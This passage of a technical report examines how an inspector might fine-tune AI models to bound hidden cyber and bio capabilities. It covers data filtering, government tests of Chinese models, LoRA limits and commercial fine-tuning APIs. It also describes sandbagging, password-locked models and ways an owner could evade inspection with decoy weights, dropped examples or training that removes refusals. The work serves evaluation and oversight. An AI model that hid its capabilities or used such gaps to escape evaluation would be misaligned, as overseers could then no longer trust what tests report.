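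In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics, with no apparent loss of general ability.

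The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on two passes through about 24,000 biology documents. Some runs updated every parameter, while others trained only a LoRA adapter. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood.

An inspector would learn very little from a low score after 375 steps about how such a model would score after 5,000. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount", since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per processor-hour.

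Good data costs far more than running the training steps. The biology documents came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. So for a model that lacks the relevant knowledge, "no working attack after 10,000 steps" describes only the cheap part of the effort. A bound is more informative if it is reported with the number of distinct examples, how close they were to the task and how much expert work went into them.

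It should also specify what the model could look up. The filtered models did well on hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Combining filtering with another safeguard prevented this, but none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. An upper bound measured without search tools would therefore not apply to someone who misuses the model with them.

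O'Brien and colleagues caution that their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case, because other attacks might extract more. They tested recall of facts in fairly small models, so it isn't clear that filtering would work as well against a skill such as writing cyberattacks, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

### Government tests of Chinese models

Governments can already get full weight access to many foreign models by downloading them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published several evaluations of Chinese open-weight models in 2026, none of which describes any fine-tuning.

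CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated it was about eight months behind the leading US models. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model's abilities in cyberattacks with those of Claude Opus 4.6, a US model released in February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at four to seven months. The two institutes tested a third Chinese model together, before its developer released the weights, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The newest assessment, from December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

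| Model | Tester | How the tester ran it | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Downloaded weights on cloud servers under its control | None described |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Downloaded weights on cloud servers under its control | None described; no version with the model's safeguards removed |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Without using the developers' own services | None described; no model-specific elicitation |
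| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | A hosted model, with a limited choice of tests | None described |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Through an API, as released, according to Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* | None described |

This hardly matters for the December result, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a leading US model from June, on three simulated networks. Even without further training, a high score is a lower bound on the model's capability.

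The estimates of how far a model lags are less reliable, because better elicitation could raise its score and shrink the gap. AISI acknowledges that its setup probably underestimated the open models slightly. Even small choices can affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt format recommended by the developer, Z.ai.

Two findings suggest that fine-tuning would have added little in these cases. GLM-5.2 never refused the attack-writing tasks in CAISI's tests, and in the gpt-oss study, extra cybersecurity training barely improved a model that didn't refuse. Neither finding rules out sandbagging, though. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

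The institutes could probably have afforded basic fine-tuning. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* cites an April 2026 study in which about $500 of fine-tuning cut refusals by an earlier Kimi model from 100% to 5% on a standard test. Training a model to write better attacks would cost more, but CAISI already uses a suitable test, ExploitBench, which was developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It awards 16 flags for progress towards a working attack, and an inspector could use them as rewards for reinforcement learning.

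### Whether the files contain the right model

An inspector who has a model's weights can't tell from them whether anyone else uses that version. The owner may sell access to a different version or keep a stronger one for its own staff. The published files are the right ones to test if the inspector wants to know what people could do with a published model. Claims about the owner's commercial service, or about what the owner's government could use, need further evidence.

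Versions of a model can differ for harmless reasons. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments on a near-final checkpoint, and Wallace and colleagues say its final capabilities were similar to the released model's. CAISI had to choose between two forms of GLM-5.2 that store weights at different precision, and it picked the compressed one because Z.ai seemed to be using it for its own customers.

An owner may also weaken a model on purpose before releasing it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before it released the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot announced the change as a safety measure. But an inspector who fine-tuned the published weights would measure the weaker model and could learn little about any stronger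 version Moonshot had kept.

An owner who wanted to deceive the inspector could do the same in secret. A decoy that relied on ordinary safeguards would work poorly, because the inspector's training would probably remove them. A version trained on filtered data would work much better, because it would lack the knowledge, so the inspector's low score would be accurate for the files it had received. Training such a decoy from scratch would be expensive, but an owner that already makes a filtered version for public release could use that.

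The checks that CAISI described might not catch such a decoy. CAISI reproduced some of the developers' published scores to rule out errors in its setup. Matching those scores also gives some assurance that the files contain roughly the advertised model. But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models did about equally well on general tests, so two models could score alike on science or mathematics questions and still differ greatly in one dangerous field.

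A checksum is useful only if the inspector has something to compare it with. If the owner lets the inspector compute checksums on the machines that serve customers, a match would indicate that the delivered files are the same as the deployed ones. Without access to those machines, the inspector can statistically compare the outputs of the delivered and deployed models. Neither method can find an undisclosed model that the owner keeps on other machines. To find one, the inspector would need records of past training runs, interviews with staff or intelligence from other sources.

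Even with the right weights, an inspector may have only part of what the owner uses. A company can combine a model with specialised search tools, or with software that divides an attack among several copies of it. An inspector that receives only the weights has to build its own version of these tools, and a poor version lowers the model's score.

### What the inspector may lack

A common method of training a large model needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and the optimiser's running averages. A model with 120 billion parameters would therefore need 1.9 terabytes, or about 14 Nvidia H200 processors. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class, and a model of that size would need 48 terabytes, or about 340 H200s. Both estimates exclude the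 memory needed to process the training examples. Reinforcement learning also requires generating large numbers of attempts.

An outside inspector can get hardware more easily than experience. OpenAI used the same reinforcement learning software it uses to train its own reasoning models, and its researchers knew how the original model had been trained. Without the owner's code and settings, an outside inspector may tune its runs badly, which can lower the score for reasons unrelated to the model.

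This matters less if the feared misuser is a criminal group that downloads open weights. The group won't have the owner's code either, so an inspector with better equipment can make a fair estimate of what it could achieve. The inspector compares much less favourably if the feared misuser is the owner itself, or a government that can order the owner to cooperate, because that misuser has the original code and the people who wrote it. If the inspector's training falls short of theirs, its government can learn little from a low score about what they could achieve.

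### Training in the owner's building

Many owners would refuse to send the weights of a closed model to anyone, least of all a foreign government. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert set out the security objections in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a Google-supported report for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts and identified seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities from what the evaluator sees, stolen login details, access that outlasts the evaluation, and someone turning the model into a weapon.

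Hurel and colleagues propose rating these risks for six types of access and matching them with technical, procedural and contractual controls. Evaluators would get only the access they need, for a limited time. The framework covers private evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not government regulators. An inspector working for a rival state is an even harder case, because they list exploitation by state-sponsored actors as a danger of granting access.

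Training at the owner's site answers part of the objection. The inspector brings its code and data into a secure room, runs the training there, and leaves with only the results. The owner can make theft very slow by limiting how much data leaves the building each day, though it would also have to search people for storage devices. A model of three trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up about three terabytes. At one gigabyte a day, copying it out would take more than eight years, while the scores and transcripts from 200 attempts would probably fit within the first day's allowance.

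Trade secrets are harder to protect in this way, since an inspector can remember what it reads. Training code may be worth more to a competitor than the weights, because the code would help with the next model too. An owner could offer the code as a program that the inspector can run but not read. The inspector would then have to trust that the program doesn't skip examples, though it could partly check this by using its own code to measure the loss before and after the run.

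The inspector also takes a risk if it uses the owner's machines, because their software could record the private examples or alter the results. The inspector could instead bring its own machines and leave their storage behind to be destroyed, or the two sides could use a neutral facility and examine the equipment together before anyone loads the weights. Trusted execution environments, which are processors that can attest which code they ran, could reduce how much each side has to trust the other.

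Someone must also decide what happens to the trained model. If the inspector succeeds, it will be better at writing attacks than the model the owner supplied. OpenAI chose not to release the versions it had trained for the gpt-oss study. The owner will want to erase the trained model, but that would destroy the best evidence if the owner later disputes the finding. The two sides could agree beforehand to keep an encrypted copy at the site that neither can open alone.

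## What training only a LoRA adapter can reveal

An owner that refuses to hand over a model's weights may still let the inspector train a LoRA adapter while the weights stay frozen. This restricts how training can change the model, so a low score could also mean that the adapter was too small to bring out a capability the model has.

### How an adapter changes a model

Most of a language model's weights form large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of such a matrix, W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left W alone and trained two thin matrices, A and B, to produce a correction:

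W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank. B starts at zero, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, as used in Llama models with 70 billion parameters, has 67.1 million entries. At rank 16, A and B have 131,072 entries each. The adapter therefore has 262,144 trainable entries, or 0.39% as many as the matrix.

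The product BA is a sum of r simple pieces. Each piece measures how far the input points in one direction, then adds a proportional amount of one fixed output. A rank-16 adapter responds to at most 16 of the 8,192 independent directions an input can have, and only W acts on the others. Raising the rank adds directions, and at rank 8,192, BA could be any matrix the size of W. Hu and colleagues point out that full-rank adapters on every matrix would be roughly as flexible as full fine-tuning.

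The constant α scales the correction. Changing it has much the same effect as changing the learning rate, so Hu and colleagues kept it fixed. Dividing by the rank r keeps the first training steps about the same size at every rank. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) describes early learning curves so similar across ranks that the researchers suspected a bug.

### Why a small change may be enough

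Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. With 4.7 million trained parameters, LoRA scored 73.4% at turning questions into database queries, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning. At judging whether one sentence follows from another, LoRA scored 91.7% and full fine-tuning scored 89.5%. An adapter of rank 1 did about as well as one of rank 64 when it covered two matrices in each attention layer. But Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work for every task, for example adapting a model to a language it had not been trained on.

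Eliciting an existing skill looks more like the database queries than like the new language. In the experiments in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, closing most of the gap to full fine-tuning took fewer parameters than a rank-16 adapter has on a single large matrix.

Reinforcement learning can work with even fewer trained parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) built a shrunken form of LoRA and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems. The model's score rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes, and to 95% with 120. When the model was trained on worked solutions instead, it reached only 84% with 120 parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model copying a solution must learn its wording along with its method, while a reward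 indicates what matters.

They also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. That makes the result a good demonstration of elicitation, but little evidence of how many parameters a model needs to learn something new. Even on mathematics, a small adapter did not always match full fine-tuning. A version of the model specialised in mathematics averaged 55.0% over six tests with about 100,000 trained parameters, against 59.5% with full fine-tuning, a figure that Morris and colleagues took from earlier work.

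Thinking Machines offers a way to estimate how large an adapter has to be. An attempt graded only as right or wrong provides about one bit of information. One of its reinforcement learning runs used 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which provides 320,000 bits at most. A rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already has about 3 million parameters. In these experiments, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning.

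For training on worked examples, the article gives rough figures of 2 bits of storage per network parameter and 1 bit of information per token in a typical dataset. If the inspector's 2,000 worked attacks average 3,000 tokens, they contain about 6 million bits. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 adapter could barely hold them, while a rank-16 adapter could hold about 96 million bits. The estimate is crude because the 2-bit figure comes from very long training on artificial data, and because the inspector doesn't need the adapter to memorise every token.

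### Where full fine-tuning does better

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) present the best-known evidence against LoRA in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and searched for the best learning rate for each method. Some runs used ordinary text from the field, as in pretraining, and others used questions with answers. The table gives the best scores at rank 256, on short Python problems for the programming runs and school mathematics for the mathematics runs.

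| Training data | Size | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages | Up to 20 billion tokens | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Programming questions with answers | 73 million tokens, repeated | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics questions with answers | 103 million tokens, repeated | 63.4% | 64.2% |

On the raw text, the gap between full fine-tuning and the adapter grew as training went on. Full fine-tuning got about as far with 4 billion tokens of Python as the adapter did with 20 billion. On questions with answers, rank 256 caught up, but lower ranks did not always. After four passes through the programming questions, rank 16 had reached 35.8% and rank 64 had reached 41.7%.

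These results are a useful check on the bit count. A rank-16 adapter on this model can hold about 80 million bits, barely enough for 73 million tokens, so its poor score is expected. A rank-64 adapter has more than four times the capacity it needs by this count, yet it still fell well short. The inspector's 16-fold margin is somewhat reassuring because it is close to the margin rank 256 had here, but a two- or threefold margin would not be.

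Thinking Machines got better results with LoRA, using newer Llama and Qwen models and ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets for instruction-following and reasoning. When the data exceeded an adapter's capacity, the adapter kept learning but more slowly, and lower-rank adapters fell behind sooner. The article measured loss on the data, which gives cleaner curves than test scores but is further from what an inspector cares about. Thinking Machines also sells a LoRA training service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in LoRA doing well. Baseten (2025), another company that sells AI infrastructure, saw a similar pattern when training models to write clinical notes. Adapters of rank 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while those of rank 8 and above kept up.

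The inspector's 2,000 examples are well below these limits, but two kinds of capability could exceed them. One is knowledge that the owner removed from the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attempts to restore such knowledge used roughly 150 million distinct tokens, which by the same estimate is more than a rank-16 adapter could hold. The other is the ability to carry out long tasks. If each worked attack ran to 100,000 tokens of commands and output, 2,000 of them would contain about 200 million bits.

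But LoRA recovered suppressed knowledge better than full fine-tuning on some of Che and colleagues' unlearned models.

The gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA can also disappear when a model gets many attempts. Biderman and colleagues let their trained models try each programming problem up to 256 times. Full fine-tuning beat a rank-256 LoRA adapter when the models had fewer than 64 attempts, but above that the two were equal. An inspector who gives the model 200 attempts and needs only one success may therefore lose less by using an adapter than single-attempt scores suggest.

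### What the model forgets

Training can damage other abilities that the test needs. To attack a server, a model has to read documentation, plan and recover from mistakes, and the training examples may not exercise all of these abilities. LoRA often does less of this damage. After training on programming questions, Biderman and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of common sense and general knowledge, while their model with a rank-64 adapter averaged 50.9%.

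Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause in the weights. They broke each weight matrix down into its singular vectors, the directions along which it acts, ordered by strength. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the existing directions, while LoRA added strong new ones, called "intruder dimensions", that were unlike any in the original matrix. When the researchers weakened these new directions after training, the model recovered much of its ability to handle ordinary text and lost little of its new skill.

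Two models with the same score on the trained task can behave differently on other tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, but forgot more with some choices of α and learning rate. LoRA also tended to forget earlier tasks when a model was trained on several in turn. An inspector might well work in stages, first training away refusals, then teaching the model to use tools, then showing it attacks. An inspector who uses an adapter should retest the earlier skills after each stage.

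### Reinforcement learning with larger adapters

Raising the rank of a small adapter can fail to overcome its limits, as Kazakov and Javat (2026) show in *Structure Over Scale*. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems, with the same settings at every rank.

| Trained part | Score |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 79.3% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.1% |
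| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.1% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 4.7% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2.3% |
| All weights | 77.3% |

The larger adapters had more than enough capacity, so something in the training must have gone wrong. Larger batches did not help, and at twice the batch size rank 64 collapsed too. Thinking Machines had trained the same base model at rank 128 without a collapse, using the best learning rate for each rank. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the whole combination of settings, and they accept that tuning each rank separately could move the point of collapse.

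The differences among the scores above 70% probably mean little, because full fine-tuning averaged 73.2% across three random seeds with a spread of 7.6 points. On logic puzzles, rank 8 scored 11.8% and full fine-tuning 19.1%. Low ranks may therefore do worse than full fine-tuning outside mathematics, but Kazakov and Javat ran that comparison only once.

Two other base models in the study, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, scored below 4% on the hard problems with every adapter. Kazakov and Javat did not have the resources to fully fine-tune them. The two models may have lacked the ability, solved too few problems at the start to learn from the rewards, or needed changes that the adapters couldn't make. An inspector who could train only an adapter and got a low score would not know which of these explained it.

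### Which layers the adapter can reach

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. Thinking Machines considers it a mistake to put adapters only on the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues did, followed by many later users. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, attention-only adapters at rank 256 did worse than MLP-only adapters at rank 128, although both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones did not improve results further.

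Many of the largest open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, use a mixture-of-experts design. Their MLP layers are split into many separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on three such models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. The two tasks were mathematics and sorting requests by what the user wanted. Adapters on the experts alone averaged 68.6%, compared with 61.7% for attention-only adapters of similar size.

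Attention-only training also lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by 10.4 points, compared with 3.3 for training the experts. An inspector who could train only the attention layers would therefore have a less effective method and end up with a worse model.

Within the experts, rank mattered much less, with rank 1 averaging 68.5% and rank 2 averaging 69.1%. Li and colleagues explain that so narrow a change can do so much because the frozen parts of an expert respond differently to each input and pass the adapter's correction on in different forms. After the mathematics training, rank-1 adapters changed a layer's output along the equivalent of about 64 independent directions. The main experiments did not include full fine-tuning, so they can't show how much the best adapter still missed.

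Owners may want to restrict adapters further, to a few experts in each layer. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) found that adapters on the 25% of experts that handled the most tokens did about as well as adapters on all of them, in two models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. But it picked the experts by running the model on the task first. If an owner picked them from ordinary customer traffic, the experts that process attack code might stay frozen.

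For an inspector negotiating access, the choice of layers therefore deserves more attention than the rank. With 2,000 examples, going from rank 64 to rank 16 would probably lower scores only slightly. Leaving the MLP layers out of the adapter could lower them by several points on any task, even with very little data.

### Hidden capabilities that suit an adapter too well

The tests in which fine-tuning recovered a hidden capability are weaker evidence for LoRA than they look, because of how researchers hide the capability. If they lock a model by training a rank-16 adapter and adding it to the weights, each original matrix W that it changes becomes W + BA, ignoring the scaling constant. An inspector's adapter of the same rank, on the same matrices, can learn −BA and restore W exactly, though training may not find that solution.

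A lock made by full fine-tuning comes with no such guarantee. Biderman and colleagues found that the changes full fine-tuning made to their models' matrices had a rank 10 to 100 times that of typical LoRA adapters. A small adapter couldn't fully reverse such a change, though reversing the part that matters for one task may take a far lower rank. The rank of the final change is a poor guide to what that would take. *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that rank also constrains the course of training, and that the final rank alone can't predict the effect on performance.

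The sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' game were also made by fine-tuning a finished Llama model. Recovering their capabilities is therefore weak evidence about whether a capability hidden during pretraining could be recovered, because every weight is still changing then and later training can build on the concealment. The toy models that Greenblatt and colleagues locked from the start are closer to that case. Training adapters of different ranks on similar models of realistic size would test LoRA more severely than unlocking a finished model does.

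### Using LoRA by choice or by necessity

An inspector who holds the weights may choose LoRA as the training method to save money. LoRA freezes the model's original parameters, so each takes up only the two bytes that store it, an eighth of what full fine-tuning needs. A model with 120 billion parameters would fit on two H200 processors instead of 14, and one with three trillion would fit on 43 instead of about 340. These figures exclude the adapter and the memory for processing examples. Thinking Machines estimates that each training step also needs only slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning.

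This inspector can raise the rank, move the adapter to other layers, or pay for one full fine-tuning run to see whether the score improves. It can also merge a trained adapter into the weights and start a new one. Ten rounds at rank 16 can produce a combined weight change of rank 160, although Shuttleworth and colleagues' results suggest that the model may forget more with each round.

An inspector who trains through a service can do only what the owner permits, and the owner may cap the adapter's rank. The cap may have an ordinary commercial reason, since one server can hold a single copy of the model and many customers' adapters, and small adapters take up less memory. The cap affects only one premise of the inspector's argument, that the training was strong enough. Working through a service also puts the other premises in doubt, because the inspector can't see which frozen model the adapter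 is added to or confirm that the server applies the adapter during the test.

### Reading a low score under a rank cap

The simplest way for the inspector to look for signs that the rank cap is holding the model back is to train at several ranks, such as 4, 16 and 64, tuning the learning rate for each. In Biderman and colleagues' programming runs, the score was still climbing from rank 16 to rank 64, so an inspector capped at 64 would have known that the limit mattered. If no attack works at any rank, the score can't show a trend, but the loss on worked examples of attacks held out of training still might.

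As a second check, Donoway and colleagues suggest dividing excess description length, the measure of absorbed information described earlier, by the number of trained parameters to see whether an adapter is full. If the inspector's 48-million-parameter adapter absorbed 500,000 bits, that is about 0.01 bits per parameter, far below the rough limit of 2. *Bits That Count* reports that capacity limits of this kind predict when LoRA will fall behind full fine-tuning. A low figure doesn't prove that the training worked, since Kazakov and Javat's rank-256 adapters had plenty of room and learned almost nothing.

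If these checks show no strain, and the adapter covered the MLP layers and trained on examples of the exact task, a low score is good evidence against explanations such as a habit of refusing or a password lock of the kind researchers have built. The training would probably have removed either one. In the running numerical example, suppose the rank cap raises the chance of missing a hidden capability from 5% to 10%. If the owner is honest, the probability of a hidden capability after a low score then rises from 2.2% to 4.3%. A one-in-five chance that the owner interfered would raise it to 9.4%, so doubts about the owner can easily matter more than the rank.

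The score is much weaker evidence about what the model could learn. Someone with the full weights might still restore removed knowledge by training on hundreds of millions of tokens, or teach the model long attacks that would exceed the adapter's capacity. Another customer of the same service faces the same cap, so the result is a fair guide to what that customer could do with similar data and effort. To estimate how much more a state that had stolen the weights could achieve without the cap, the inspector could take an open-weight model of similar size and design, train it on the same 2,000 examples with and without the cap, and compare the scores.

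## How fine-tuning through the owner's API works

When an inspector fine-tunes a model through the owner's API, the owner runs the training and returns only the name of a model the inspector can query. OpenAI documents its service in enough detail to follow one job from start to finish. The service is for businesses that want a model to follow their format or style, so OpenAI has had little reason to prove that it runs the training they ask for.

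### One job from start to finish

To submit its 2,000 worked attacks, the inspector writes them to a text file with one example per line, each made up of a prompt and the answer the model should learn to give. OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* gives the minimum as ten examples and recommends starting with 50. The inspector can later download the stored file and compare it with the original. A match confirms that the upload worked, but the owner could still have left examples out of the training.

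OpenAI validates the file before training on it. An owner may also screen the examples at this point and reject any that break its rules, and a file full of working attacks is an obvious candidate for rejection. The inspector can't see whether the owner has dropped some lines.

The inspector also chooses a base model and a method. The guide lists supervised fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The service also supports training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with a grader the customer defines. A job can start from a model the customer has already fine-tuned, so the inspector could train away refusals in one job and teach attacks in the next. But the inspector has to trust that the weights behind the name "GPT-4.1" are the ones other customers use.

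For supervised training, OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* lists settings for the batch size, the number of epochs and a learning-rate multiplier. OpenAI picks a value for any setting left on "auto". OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference describes the multiplier as a scaling factor, so an inspector who sets it to 2 doubles the learning rate but may not know what that rate is. The list has no option for choosing which layers to train, supplying a loss function or setting an adapter's rank.

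The customer can also fix the random seed. OpenAI expects two jobs with the same seed and settings to give the same result, except in rare cases. If a repeat run gives a very different result, the inspector has a reason to ask questions. Matching results are less informative, because they would also occur if the owner dropped the same 1,000 examples both times.

OpenAI then trains the model on its own machines. The inspector can see whether the job is waiting, running or finished, and how many tokens it has processed. If the worked attacks average 3,000 tokens, three epochs should come to 18 million. A total of 9 million would suggest that half the data was missing. The inspector can also upload a second file of examples for validation, and OpenAI will report the model's results on them during training. These figures are good for catching accidents, but OpenAI computes all of them, and a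 dishonest owner could report 18 million tokens whatever it had done.

OpenAI saves a checkpoint after each epoch and keeps the last three, so a three-epoch run keeps all of its checkpoints. If an ability peaked after the fourth epoch of a ten-epoch run, that checkpoint would have been deleted by the end of the run, and the inspector could not test it.

Before the inspector can use the trained model, OpenAI tests its behaviour in 13 categories and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. One category, "illicit", covers instructions for illicit acts, so the better the inspector's training works, the more likely OpenAI is to block the model before the inspector can test it. OpenAI reports which categories failed and suggests using this to guide retraining, which is sensible advice for a business but would undo the inspector's work. A block does indicate that the trained model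 gives prohibited answers fairly readily, though the attacks in those answers may not work.

If the model passes, the inspector gets a model name beginning with something like "ft:gpt-4.1-mini" and sends its 200 attempts to that name. The name includes the base model and its version, but the owner assigns it, and the inspector has no files from which to compute a checksum. The attempts also run on the owner's machines, so the owner could learn what the test looks like.

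### How the services differ

Google sells fine-tuning of its Gemini models through its cloud platform, Vertex AI. Amazon does the same for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Tinker, the LoRA service from Thinking Machines, works differently from the other three.

| Service | Models it trains | What the customer controls, apart from the data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family | Batch size, epochs, learning-rate multiplier, seed |
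| Google Vertex AI | Gemini | Batch size, epochs, learning rate and adapter size, as of 2024 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude | Batch size, epochs and learning-rate multiplier, as of 2024 |
| Tinker | Open-weight models | Loss, learning rate and order of the examples at every step; adapter rank |

Google's service has an adapter-size setting, which implies that it trains an adapter. OpenAI's guide does not mention adapters, but Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, says it fine-tunes them with LoRA. An inspector may therefore be training an adapter without knowing its rank or which layers it covers.

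On Bedrock and Microsoft's cloud, the host runs the training instead of the model's builder. This could help an inspector who suspects the builder of interfering, since the builder would need the host's cooperation to drop training examples. It would not help if the builder had given the host a weakened model. An inspector working for a rival government may also doubt that two companies from the same country are independent.

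Tinker splits a job into individual training steps. The inspector writes a program that runs on the inspector's own computer and sends one batch of examples at a time. Tinker's servers run the model on the batch, compute the gradients and return the log-probability that the model gave to each token. The program then sends a command to update the adapter at a specified learning rate. Between steps, it can request sample answers, save the adapter, or change the data if the loss stops falling. The inspector's usual run would take 375 steps.

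This gives the inspector much better information than a single progress report. The inspector can use the log-probabilities to compute the loss itself on any example, before and after an update. Those log-probabilities still come from the company's servers, but the inspector can check them by downloading the same model, repeating a few steps on its own machines and comparing the numbers, allowing for small rounding differences. This check is possible because Tinker trains open-weight models, but nobody outside the company could do it with a closed model.

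The owner of a closed model could still copy the design without releasing the model's weights. The inspector would then control nearly everything about the training except the base model, and would have to trust that the owner's servers held the right model and applied the updates.

### When the service can't teach

In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how well commercial fine-tuning services taught models new facts. They trained three OpenAI models and two Google models on material the models could not have known or had learned only in an older version. The full dataset has 625 training questions and 1,075 test questions.

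The new facts came from news reports published in September 2024 and from invented people with names like Falekefud Rabajevu, each with a random weight, job and home town. The updated facts came from recent changes to medical guidelines and from a programming library in which the researchers had renamed functions. After training, the researchers repeated the original questions to see whether the model had memorised the answers. They then tested whether it could use the facts, with reworded questions, short descriptions of patients, or requests for a line of code. The table gives each model's best score, whatever number of epochs produced it.

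| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original questions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 6% |
| News, reworded | 98% | 66% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Invented people, original questions | 100% | 99% | 91% | 4% | 5% |
| Invented people, reworded | 89% | 35% | 19% | 2% | 1% |
| Medicine, original questions | 96% | 60% | 72% | 16% | 26% |
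| Medicine, patient descriptions | 54% | 36% | 30% | 16% | 22% |
| Code, original questions | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Code, writing a line | 18% | 6% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

Across all five models, the average score was 37% for new facts on the reworded questions and 19% for updated facts on the patient descriptions and coding requests. Wu and colleagues suggest that updates are harder because the model has to replace what it has already learned. Even when a model learned a fact, it could misapply it. One that had learned the temperature at a baseball game in September 2024 gave the same answer when asked about September 2030.

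The Gemini scores are the most useful part for an inspector because they are too low to be good evidence about Gemini itself. The training on invented people used 150 short answers, one at a time, for up to 30 epochs, which makes up to 4,500 steps, 12 times as many as the inspector's run. If each answer carries about 10 bits of information, the whole set contains 1,500 bits, which an adapter with only a thousand parameters could hold by the rough rule of 2 bits per parameter. The low scores are therefore unlikely to come from a shortage of capacity or from a lack of ability in what was then Google's leading model line.

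Something in the service probably kept the training too weak. After training, Gemini still mostly answered that no such person was known, although the researchers had made sure the safety filters were off. They suspect that Google's fine-tuning method could not overcome the earlier training behind these refusals. Small trials with other batch sizes and learning rates gave no improvement, but such trials can only cover settings that the services expose.

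OpenAI's GPT-4o did much worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini on reworded questions, though it was generally more capable. Wu and colleagues think that smaller models may memorise new information more easily. Different default settings for the two models would also explain the gap. Customers can't tell which explanation is right, and the researchers complain that neither company disclosed its training method.

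An inspector can run a small version of this test before sending any attacks. If the trained model can't repeat 50 invented facts after 30 epochs, its failures at the test server are not worth interpreting. Passing is only modest reassurance, because GPT-4o memorised nearly everything but could use little of it.

FineTuneBench tested the services as they were in 2024, and both companies may have changed them since. It also measured how well fine-tuning teaches a model something new rather than how well it brings out what the model can already do, so the 37% is a poor estimate of how often hosted fine-tuning would find a hidden capability.

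### What the public can still fine-tune

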